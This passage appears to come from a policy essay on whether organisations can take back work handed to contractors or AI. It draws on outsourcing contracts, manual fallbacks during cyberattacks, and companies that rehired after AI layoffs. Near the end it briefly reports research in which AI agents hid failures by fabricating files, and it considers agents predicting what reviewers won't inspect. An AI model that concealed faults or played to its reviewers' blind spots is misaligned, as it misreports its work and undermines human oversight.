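Indiana's contract with IBM let the state buy the project's dedicated equipment, which helped it keep the system running. An agency that owns its equipment but can't change the code still has to go back to the vendor whenever the rules change. Michigan's unemployment agency mainly had this software problem. It employed its own adjudicators, but they could not impose certain penalties until the vendor changed the agency's software, MiDAS.

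Data is easier to plan for. Indiana still pays a contractor, Maximus, to support eligibility work. The Indiana Family and Social Services Administration's *Professional Services Contract* with Maximus is worth up to $442m from April 2022 to December 2026. When it ends, Maximus must return or destroy claimants' health and personal records, including those it created, whichever the state prefers. The state would also need to be able to use the records, because a new caseworker couldn't tell from a file of scanned letters which claimants are still waiting for a decision.

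Agencies can hand knowledge of their processes to a vendor without noticing. In its 2006 request for proposals, the Indiana Department of Administration's *RFP 6-58*, the state said it did not intend to prescribe how a vendor would provide the services. This was sensible if the state wanted new ideas, but it left the vendor to work out the details. More than a year after signing, the parties were still drafting procedure manuals. A later request published by BidNet Direct covers training key staff as well as processing applications. An agency that outsources its training could eventually need a vendor to teach its employees their jobs.

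Maximus's contract requires it to train a successor and provide up to 60 days of help after the contract expires. It must also provide enough experienced people during the handover to maintain service standards. Sixty days may be long enough to show experienced caseworkers a new system, but it is far too short to train beginners if their work is anything like that of disability examiners, who need about two years.

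The terms about staff are therefore probably the most important. Maximus has to let a successor interview its staff, release those who agree to move and negotiate the transfer of benefits they have earned. It also has to waive any non-competition agreement if the state wants to hire one of its employees. The waiver mentions only Maximus's own employees, so the state might have to negotiate separately for staff supplied by two subcontractors, which account for about 30 percent of the contract.

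An agency's ability to take work back from a vendor depends heavily on how many of the vendor's staff agree to transfer. Suppose the agency needs 1,000 caseworkers and one experienced caseworker can supervise three recruits. If 800 of the vendor's staff transfer, the agency has to hire 200 recruits, and 67 of the 800 can supervise them. If only 200 transfer, it has to hire 800 recruits but can supervise at most 600, even if every experienced caseworker stops deciding claims to teach. A contract can stop the vendor from blocking transfers, but it can't make anyone accept a job, so the agency also has to offer decent pay.

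In March 2026, Indiana began hiring 400 people to check whether members of its Healthy Indiana Plan are eligible for Medicaid, and by late April it had brought in 50 as state employees. Roob, who is running the agency again, is preparing for new work requirements and much more frequent checks. Having more experienced caseworkers on its own payroll would make it easier for the state to end outsourcing, though that is not the purpose of the hiring.

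Heinrich and Malatesta argue that some exit terms in the IBM contract made it harder for the two sides to trust each other, because they suggested the state might not stay for the full ten years. These terms let the state leave without showing fault, step into IBM's place, take over subcontractors and buy the equipment. Heinrich and Malatesta would prefer a contract that lists fair reasons for leaving and lets the vendor recover what it has invested.

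That is a good argument against letting an agency end a contract for no reason. It is weaker against the right to take over subcontracts. That right gave Indiana access to people who already knew the work, and it earned IBM $40m. An agency could reassure its vendor by agreeing on a price for the right at the start, when both sides still expect the project to succeed.

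## Working by hand when the systems go down

Indiana could return to its old way of handling claims partly because caseworkers in 33 counties had never stopped using it. An organisation that has converted every office may not find out whether it can still work by hand until its computers fail. The failures described here began with cyberattacks or breakdowns rather than staffing cuts, but people faced the same problem of doing the work without the software.

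### Restarting a power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. One of the companies lost 30 substations at about 15:30 and had reconnected everyone by 18:56.

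The companies did this without their central control software, which was still infected. Two months later they were still running their grids under constraints, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.

SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian companies were also fairly automated. E-ISAC and SANS think this made them attractive targets, because an attacker could open breakers at many substations remotely. But the companies still had breakers that worked by hand and crews who could get to them.

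The job was also quite simple. A local grid normally keeps supplying power without its control software unless something opens a breaker, so the crews mainly had to close the breakers safely. A benefits office working by hand would have to make thousands of separate judgements.

### Norsk Hydro's plants

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network on 19 March 2019 to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

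After ransomware took down Norsk Hydro's systems, its staff worked with pen and paper. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes managers at one plant digging through paper files to complete customers' orders. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published this account, so it probably shows the company at its best.

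Hydro's output figures give a more mixed picture. Two days after the attack, its Extruded Solutions division was running at half its capacity, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). A week later, Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* gave these figures:

| Part of the company | Output nine days after the attack |
|---|---|
| Energy; Bauxite & Alumina | Normal |
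| Primary Metal; Rolled Products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded Solutions: three extrusion and tubing units | 80–85% on average |
| Extruded Solutions: Building Systems | 40–50% |

Building Systems had only restarted production two days earlier, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*.

Extruded Solutions makes components for carmakers, builders and other customers. Its workers could operate many of the machines by hand, but they also had to know what each customer had ordered. That may be why the division recovered more slowly than the smelters, or the attack may have done more damage to its systems.

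Hydro eventually put the total cost at about 800m Norwegian kroner, above the 650m to 750m it had estimated in *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets*. Even the divisions that kept production close to normal relied on labour-intensive workarounds.

### Irish hospitals go back to paper

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, shut down all its computer systems on 14 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Hospital staff lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a key for unlocking the files after six days.

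The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found large differences in how well staff coped. Those in community services were used to paper charts and adapted quickly. Others had never worked with paper records and risked missing relevant information because the format was different. Messengers carried samples and test results around hospitals, and some staff tracked beds on whiteboards. One surgeon asked where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation.

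PwC concluded that the parts of the health service still using paper were arguably the best equipped to keep going. Ireland South Women & Infants Directorate's *More digitally advanced hospitals hardest hit by cyber attack* names Cork University Maternity Hospital and University Hospital Kerry as the worst affected in its area. These findings are a poor argument for staying on paper, though, because hospitals also need to work well on ordinary days. PwC saw the remaining paper as a sign of how much the health service still had to modernise.

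In a smaller failure in England, a large hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks in 2016. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues spoke to 16 of its staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience of a major healthcare IT breakdown?* (2021). Consultants, the most senior doctors, were mostly untroubled by the loss of routine blood tests, but junior doctors had a much harder time. Several consultants had trained before hospitals ordered so many tests, and said they went back to older clinical skills.

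This is the pattern Bainbridge worried about. However, the consultants were judging themselves, and the junior doctors said that, without the test results, some consultants were much more cautious than others.

The hospital's internal review found that the outage had harmed nobody, although a pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of 59 case studies from 13 countries, found clinically significant harm to patients at other hospitals, across many kinds of care.

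### The parts of a manual fallback

A manual fallback needs a written procedure, current records, equipment, legal authority and enough people who have practised it. An organisation can lose any of these without anyone deciding to give it up.

Staff have little reason to update a written procedure they never use. They may also store it on the network it is supposed to replace. Some Irish hospitals couldn't access their continuity plans during the attack because they had no printed copies. Many of the HSE's workarounds were also meant for the failure of a single system and didn't suit a total outage lasting months.

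An organisation that keeps every old paper file can still lose access to its current records, because the archive goes out of date once staff stop printing and filing. A digital backup may not help much either. The Rotunda, a fully digital maternity hospital in Dublin, found that its backup held only a read-only snapshot of inpatients' information from the previous seven days, according to Medical Independent's *Benefits to retaining paper systems hears Rotunda board*. Paper also creates work after the systems return. Some Irish health services hired extra people to type in the records made during the outage, some of which were probably duplicated or wrong.

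Organisations tend to discard equipment when it breaks or someone needs the space. When the HSE lost its email and networked phones, staff turned to mobile phones, analogue phones and fax machines. Yet it would have been sensible for a manager to throw out an old fax machine the year before.

Legal authority is easier to overlook. On 21 May, a week after they started working without computers, Irish doctors, nurses and midwives received clinical indemnity, which protects them against the cost of negligence claims. PwC also found confusion about which decisions belonged to the HSE and which to individual hospitals. A benefits agency could lose the authority to work by hand if it rewrote its rules around new software, for instance by making a decision valid only once the system has recorded it.

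People practised in working by hand become scarcer as skills fade and experienced staff leave. Retirees filled this gap at Norsk Hydro in 2019, but each year fewer of an organisation's retirees will remember the old system or be willing and able to come back.

Even a fully skilled team may be too small to do the work by hand, because managers usually set staffing by what people can do with the software. The English pathology service handled about 2,000 samples a day and had relied on computers for 30 years. When it went back to paper, it couldn't keep up, and extra staff were hard to find because the work was specialised. The hospital told its doctors to request only urgent tests.

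If processing a sample by hand took three times as long, the same staff could handle about 670 samples a day. With doctors ordering tests as usual, about 28,000 samples would be waiting after three weeks, even if the staff needed no retraining.

A realistic drill would reveal many of these gaps before an emergency. PwC pointed out that rigorous testing could have exposed the missing printed plans and the lack of other ways to communicate. It recommended annual exercises that include the loss of critical systems. To check whether it had enough people, an organisation would also need staff to work through a normal day's cases, because a tabletop discussion can't measure how long the work takes.

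### The US Navy goes back to the stars

The US Navy deliberately dropped celestial navigation, then had to rebuild the manual skill. Navigators use a sextant to measure angles to the sun, moon, planets and stars, and work out the ship's position from them. The method is much less precise than GPS, the satellite system that replaced it, but an enemy can't jam it.

The US Naval Academy, which trains future officers, cut its celestial navigation course in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). The Navy's own announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says the academy removed the subject in 2006. Both dates could be right if some teaching continued after the full course ended. The fleet also stopped its celestial navigation training in 2006.

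In NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, gave a reason for having dropped celestial navigation. Young officers had to learn a complex electronic navigation system, and training time was limited. Fallback skills are often lost this way, because people need training on the new system immediately and practice in the old skill seems as if it can wait.

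The U.S. Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. It had become worried about attacks on GPS and wanted officers to understand the basics of navigation.

The Naval Academy still had the sextants it needed to resume teaching celestial navigation, although collectors had asked for them when the course ended. It could also borrow from the course at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which mainly trains officers for commercial ships and had never stopped teaching the subject. Captain Timothy Tisch, an instructor there, shared teaching materials, and naval officers such as Lieutenant Daniel Stayton then taught the classes.

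Help from retired experts was becoming less likely. The Navigation Foundation, a nonprofit set up in the early 1980s to preserve celestial navigation, had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. Its 88-year-old founder told the Los Angeles Times that the old navigators had all died.

The academy restored much less than it had cut. Ocean Navigator reported that the new teaching was three hours of theory within a larger navigation course, and that students didn't learn to use a sextant. When Stayton asked a class of 20 whether they had ever found their position by the stars, two hesitantly raised their hands. The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave commissioned officers much more useful training, with 26 hours of classes and sextant practice.

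Even 26 hours is very short compared with the two years it takes to train a disability examiner. A ship also needs only a few people who can navigate by the stars, while a benefits agency without its software might need hundreds who can decide claims.

### Days of manual work and years of claims

Running a plant or hospital by hand for a few days is different from deciding years of claims by hand. During an outage, managers can postpone anything that isn't urgent, ask people to work longer hours and call in retirees, and everyone expects the computers to come back. Many of the HSE's workarounds couldn't last through the whole recovery, and its staff were already tired from the pandemic. PwC warned that prolonged stress leads to burnout and makes mistakes more likely. An agency that has permanently withdrawn its software can't rely on emergency measures for years.

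An outage is harsher in other ways, because it usually comes without warning and can take away email, phones and records as well as the software that makes decisions. An agency that withdraws a faulty fraud-detection program can keep its email, phones and records, and can prepare its staff in advance. So an office that struggles for a week without computers might still manage a planned return to human decisions if it has enough trained people.

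The length of an outage matters a great deal because unfinished work accumulates. Suppose an office working by hand can decide 40 percent of the claims it receives. After five working days without its software, it has three days' worth of claims waiting. If the software returns and the office can then handle 10 percent more claims than arrive, it clears the backlog in 30 working days.

After a year (250 working days) of manual work, the same office would have 150 days' worth of claims waiting. It would need another six years (1,500 working days) to clear them.

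## Companies that cut staff for AI and rehired

Some private companies have reversed staffing cuts within months, which is the best evidence that such cuts needn't be hard to reverse. Three of the best-known cases are Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford. None of the three is a very good example of a company that replaced people with AI and then rehired them, though news reports often describe them that way.

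### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It tied 45 of them to a new voice bot that sorted incoming calls, and said the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to take. The union disagreed, saying in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

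Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank had backed down by 21 August, after a three-week review. The bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it didn't need the 45 jobs. The affected employees could stay in their current roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

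The reversal took about four weeks, but the bank was mostly cancelling a cut it hadn't finished making, and anyone who chose to stay already knew the job. The bank also reversed only half of the 90 job cuts, and the Finance Sector Union was still pursuing disputes with it over workload, offshoring and AI.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023. By May 2024 its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service requests and doing work equivalent to that of 700 agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. The 700 figure measures the chatbot's output, not job losses. Klarna's headcount did fall by about 22 percent, but IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* attributes this largely to people leaving.

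In May 2025, about 17 months after the hiring freeze began, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). Klarna started with two new freelance agents, Fortune (2025) reported, and was testing a system in which agents chose their own hours. It also moved some engineers and marketing staff into support. By November 2026 Klarna was still describing the number of agents it had hired directly as "small", according to Hong. Nothing in these accounts suggests that former employees came back.

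Klarna had also never stopped using human agents. In 2025 it was still paying outside companies for a few thousand of them, and it wanted the new recruits to eventually replace them. Forkast reports that Klarna disputes having reversed course, and these facts partly support the company.

### Ford

Ford's problem was a loss of expertise. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that experienced engineers had left before passing on what they knew, so the automated tools worked from poor information. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8bn a year.

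Ford has since added about 350 experienced specialists, who run compulsory weekly design reviews, teach junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired them over three years from among its former staff and its suppliers. But in a statement published in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), Ford said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Some of the 350 had therefore never left, and it is unclear how many were returning.

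It is also unclear how many experts Ford lost to automation. The company has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but Poon was vague about why the experienced engineers left. Even if each of the 350 specialists had filled one of those jobs, Ford would have restored less than 7 percent of them.

| Company | Jobs cut | Jobs restored | Time taken | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 announced | Up to 45 | About 4 weeks | Yes, if they chose to stay |
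| Klarna | Headcount down about 22%, mostly through departures | 2 freelancers at first, then a "small number" | About 17 months from the freeze to the first agents | Apparently not |
| Ford | About 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, for many reasons | About 350 specialists | Spread over 3 years | Some |

Only Commonwealth Bank acted really quickly. Ford took longer than the Finnish accountants at AccComp, who relearned their work in about two years.

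### The rehiring surveys

Surveys suggest quick reversals are common. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) covers 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Among companies that had cut jobs for AI, 33 percent had refilled a quarter to half of them, and 36 percent had refilled more than half. About 70 percent had rehired within six months.

Rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved at 31 percent of the companies. Another 42 percent broke even and 27 percent came out ahead. Careerminds reports this in a heading as 75 percent of organisations losing money, which is wrong unless breaking even counts as a loss. Careerminds sells help for laid-off workers and a workforce planning product, so it benefits if employers worry about cutting the wrong jobs.

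The survey's design also favours fast reversals, because it covered only layoffs from the past year. Suppose companies lay people off at a steady rate, and every company eventually rehires after a delay that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 months. Only 25 percent rehire within six months. But a survey of the past year's layoffs counts only reversals that have already happened, and 75 percent of those will have taken six months or less. So Careerminds could have found its 70 percent even if most reversals are slow. But this doesn't explain the large share of jobs that companies had already refilled.

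Robert Half, a recruitment firm that earns money when companies hire, found a lower rate of 32 percent, but sources differ on what the figure measures. Hong describes it as the share of US hiring managers at organisations that had cut jobs because of AI who then reinstated the same or similar roles. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes it as a share of all US hiring managers. If 30 percent of organisations had cut jobs for AI, Hong's version would mean that only about 10 percent of all organisations had reversed a cut. Hong's version is more likely, because Robert Half's Canadian survey found 34 percent among employers that had cut jobs, according to HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*

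Some of this rehiring happened for reasons other than AI failing. In Robert Half's US survey, 39 percent of the managers who had reinstated jobs cited higher business demand. Some companies also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, as OpenAI's Sam Altman has said (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). If such a company hires again when business improves, the rehiring will appear in surveys as a reversal of an AI layoff, even though AI didn't cause the layoff.

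In a widely reported survey by SHL, which sells tests for assessing workers, 19 percent of American respondents said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That share can't be right for the whole country, because it would mean roughly 30 million of the about 160 million Americans with jobs. US employers attributed about 176,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's count misses many cuts, but surely not the more than 99 percent it would have to miss for the true total to be 30 million.

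### The "55 percent regret" figure

Many articles report that 55 percent of employers regret laying people off for AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, attributes the figure to the research firm Forrester, but it seems to come from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a survey of 1,163 senior leaders in February and March 2025. Orgvue sells workforce planning software.

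Of those leaders, 39 percent said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of that group admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 250 leaders, or 21 percent of everyone surveyed. Admitting a wrong decision isn't quite the same as regretting the layoffs, since a leader who thinks the company cut the wrong 50 people may still be glad that it cut 50.

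ITPro discussed Orgvue's survey alongside a Forrester forecast on the same subject, and other writers may have mixed up the two.

### Forecasts are not findings

In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester predicted that half of layoffs attributed to AI would be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning abroad or at lower wages. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would need to rehire 30 percent of the employees they had laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. Both firms sell research and advice to the executives who make these decisions.

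The three forecasts measure different things. A company that lays off 1,000 people and rehires 10 counts fully towards Gartner's first forecast but hardly towards its second. Forrester expects lower wages and Gartner expects higher costs, but they could both be right. If former employees ask for more money, as 51 percent of those in SHL's survey did, a company has a reason to look elsewhere for people who will work for less.

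Gartner's February announcement also included results from an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20 percent of whom had cut agents because of AI. Reversals can't be very widespread if few companies made the cuts.

### What staff records show

Employers' own records should be more reliable than managers' answers. Visier, which analyses personnel data, studied 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that the companies had rehired 5.3 percent of the employees they let go (HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*). TechSpot notes that rehiring had been rising steadily.

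The 5.3 percent doesn't directly contradict Careerminds' very different results, because Visier counted laid-off people who returned, whereas Careerminds asked about jobs that companies had refilled. If a company cuts 100 jobs and gives 40 of them to new people, it has refilled 40 percent of the jobs and rehired nobody. Together, the figures suggest that when jobs come back, they mostly go to someone else. A company that refills jobs this way restores its headcount but has to train people again.

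Job listings offer weaker support for the surveys. The Washington Times (2026) reported that listings for marketers, copywriters, content moderators and human resources administrators had partly recovered by March. It also reported that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added workers in redefined roles. The numbers are undisclosed, so it is impossible to say how much of their cuts these companies have reversed.

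### Why some reversals were quick

A company can rebuild its staff quickly if new hires learn the job quickly. Siemiatkowski suggested that some of Klarna's own customers could work as agents, which would make little sense for a job that took years to learn. Disability examiners, by contrast, need about two years of training. Ford's work was also difficult, but Ford could avoid most of the training by promoting its own experts and hiring others from suppliers.

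Hiring experienced replacements from elsewhere depends on other employers needing the same skill. A car company can recruit engineers who have spent decades designing parts for other companies. But an agency that decides unemployment claims under its own state's law will struggle to find anyone who has done the same work, except its former staff.

Former staff are easiest to get back soon after they leave. Only 8 percent of the replaced workers in SHL's survey said they would refuse to return under any circumstances, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). But after a few years, even a willing former employee may have retired or taken another job. Commonwealth Bank avoided this problem by reversing its decision before most of the affected staff could have left.

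Companies can also spend money more freely. Commonwealth Bank took three weeks to decide to keep paying 45 people, whereas a government department may first have to find matching savings, as in Australia. Ford also had a strong financial reason to act. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, its 350 specialists would cost $70m, or about 1.5 percent of what recalls were costing. When a benefits agency wrongly rejects a claim, the claimant bears most of the cost, so the agency may be under much less pressure to hire.

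Both companies also still had people doing the work the old way. Commonwealth Bank's bot only sorted calls, which people then answered, and Klarna's contractors were handling customers every day. Both companies could send more work to people without reconstructing any procedures, much as Indiana could while 33 counties still used its old system.

A public agency could meet several of these conditions while a private company met none. An insurer that replaced most of its specialist claims assessors and waited five years to admit the mistake would probably find rebuilding about as hard as a government would.

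### What the figures hide

Counts of refilled jobs can include jobs that returned in a different form. Forrester warned that more employers will hire low-paid "ghost workers", often abroad, to do work that customers think AI is doing. Its example was Amazon's checkout-free shopping technology, which relied heavily on remote workers in India. This kind of hiring may restore an employer's capacity, but it doesn't help the people who were laid off.

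A search for the old job titles could also undercount rehiring, because it would miss people rehired under new titles. Bussewitz reports that it is unclear how common reversals are, partly because companies don't always publicise them.

Entry-level jobs may be the least likely to come back. In Careerminds' survey, 31.5 percent of respondents said entry-level staff were the most affected by their AI layoffs, compared with 15.6 percent for mid-level staff. Ford's hiring focused on experienced workers. A company can fix an immediate problem by hiring veterans, but if it doesn't also train beginners, it will eventually run out of veterans to hire. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, gave this as a reason for the company's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

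The biggest gap in the evidence is quality. The rehiring figures from Careerminds and Robert Half count jobs, so they don't show whether customers again get correct answers as quickly as before. Of the three companies, Ford has the best data on quality. It rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new cars, which counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days. But by late June it had issued 51 recalls in 2026, more than double the number from any other carmaker in the US, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Ford says recalls lag behind improvements in design, which is plausible because they can involve cars it built years ago. If Ford is right, it will take several more years to find out how well the new engineers have done.

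## Whether the argument holds for more capable AI

Ford could rebuild its team of experts because it and its suppliers still employed people who knew how to design cars. If AI took over that work at every carmaker, most of those people might retire or change careers, leaving few for a company to rehire. But AI that capable would presumably fail less often, and a company with a faulty AI might buy a better one instead of rehiring people. More capable AI could therefore make staffing cuts harder to reverse while giving organisations fewer reasons to reverse them.

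The case for caution has four steps:

1. Organisations will hand skilled judgement to AI.
2. They will need to take some of it back.
3. By then, the people who could do the work or check it will be gone.
4. So organisations should delegate more slowly, or keep some people in practice.

The first three steps don't have to be certain for the fourth to follow, since people sensibly insure against events they don't expect. But if any of those three steps is very unlikely, the insurance is a waste of money.

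### Handing skilled judgement to AI

The first step is already happening in software. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over important parts of society through this sort of incremental adoption, without any single transformative advance.

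Cost will push organisations the same way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems in AI development. Each contestant designed experiments, which the same AI coder carried out. To reach the same result, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt and cost about a thirtieth as much. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but a manager would struggle to justify paying thirty times as much for slower progress.

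Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to verify. AI does worse where nobody can look up the answer. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers chose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

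That gap is less certain than it looks. The model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, and it rose to 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model had put in little effort too. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was also only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals.

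Organisations risk testing AI on work they can check and then trusting it with work they can't. A benefits agency can verify a sum in seconds, but may take years to find out that a refusal was unfair. In Michigan, Carmelita Colvin waited nearly six years for a judge to dismiss the state's fraud charge against her.

Managers may also misjudge what the AI contributes. Rohde cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own productivity.

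### Needing to take the work back

Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt were crude because both relied on averaging people's earnings. A modern AI checking whether someone had been overpaid would probably notice that they had lost their job halfway through the year. It could also read the employer's letter and ask for payslips.

This is a good objection to using those systems to predict how often AI will make mistakes, but a weaker one to the idea that organisations will make decisions they later have to undo. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite evidence that averaging was unreliable, and Canada launched Phoenix despite warnings that it wasn't ready. A capable AI might have given the same warnings, and ministers could have ignored it too. Better AI should reduce factual errors much more than it reduces bad policy.

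Organisations may also have to return work to people even when the AI does it well. A court may require a human decision, a vendor may withdraw a model or raise its price, or an attack may make the system unsafe to use. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include the cost of restoring human oversight in their scheme for deciding which jobs to automate. But the score stops rising once that cost reaches €500,000, so the scheme can't distinguish a reversal that costs €500,000 from one that would ruin the organisation.

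Some failures can be fixed without hiring, though. If the AI misreads one type of medical record, staff can handle those cases for a week while the vendor corrects it. AI that writes software could also make such repairs much faster than the vendor of MiDAS did, so a software update may be enough to fix many faults that would once have required a hiring campaign.

The failures that remain as AI improves could be rare and long. Gan and Gan compared two patterns of disruption in their model, each affecting the automated checker a fifth of the time. When disruptions tended to persist, the first unit of human skill was worth 78 percent more during a disruption than when disruptions came at random, but 20 percent less while the checker was working. An organisation would therefore have the least reason to maintain skill during the long periods when the checker is working, even though it could do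 so cheaply then.

Some writers think the harm would occur even if the AI never failed. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. Relying on human judgement would then look irrational, so people would stop practising it and lose both the skill and their autonomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption.

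The case for a human reserve assumes that something will interrupt the AI or make people want to stop using it. If nothing ever does, Krook's worry remains, but as a question of whether people should make their own decisions even when the AI would make better ones, which the history of pay systems and benefits offices can't settle.

### Whether anyone would be left

The organisations that recovered quickly nearly always found skilled people somewhere that hadn't automated. Norsk Hydro had retirees, the US Naval Academy had help from the Merchant Marine Academy, and Indiana could transfer caseworkers its contractors still employed. An AI vendor has no caseworkers to transfer. If every employer in a profession adopts AI within a few years, there may be no skilled people elsewhere to hire.

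Individual employers have little incentive to prevent this, because a company that pays people to stay in practice may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. In the model of Singh and colleagues, two identical companies can end up with one investing in skill and the other hiring from the shared pool of workers. That arrangement works as long as somebody keeps investing.

More encouragingly, a company in their model may keep people involved in the work to attract workers, who want jobs that build valuable skills. But this motive is strongest for workers who are already highly skilled. Without competition for staff, the company involves its least-skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. Competition can reverse that, so experts could stay in practice while beginners get little of it.

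AI also takes beginners' tasks first. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the ones organisations are most likely to automate in the near future. For example, a junior accountant who never reconciles simple accounts may not develop the judgement to deal with unusual ones.

A profession that stopped training beginners could look healthy for a long time. Suppose careers last 30 years, workers are spread evenly across career stages, and recruitment stops.

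| Years since recruitment stopped | Share of workers left | Average experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15 years |
| 10 | 67% | 20 years |
| 20 | 33% | 25 years |
| 30 | 0% | None left |

For two decades, the average worker becomes more experienced. If AI does enough of the work during that time that nobody notices a shortage, managers may think their team is stronger than before.

The remaining experts might also stop noticing the AI's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI wears down the skills needed to supervise it. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work too readily, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training rewards the AI for output that is easy to approve. They also cite research in which AI agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating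 files. If an agent could predict what its reviewer wouldn't inspect, a fault could stay hidden for a long time.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that judging a search result is far easier than following an agent through a long series of actions. That seems right, but their feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and direct evidence of skill loss on the job is thin. The colonoscopy study's result has several other possible explanations, and the Finnish accountants at AccComp recovered after relying on software for at least seven years.

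Recovery might not always be possible. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a theoretical model with a threshold beyond which an organisation stays in a low-skill state even after it reduces its use of AI. The organisation would then need a deliberate effort to rebuild its skills. AccComp needed such an effort too, so its recovery is compatible with the model.

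### AI as a teacher

Better AI could make rebuilding a workforce faster, even for jobs like disability examiner that now take years to learn. An AI could give every recruit immediate feedback on thousands of practice cases, including rare ones they might not see in a normal year.

How people use AI affects the skills they develop. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once it was gone, they scored below classmates who had never used it. In another study they cite, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code without help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving junior workers tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdrawing the AI's help. Shell already requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

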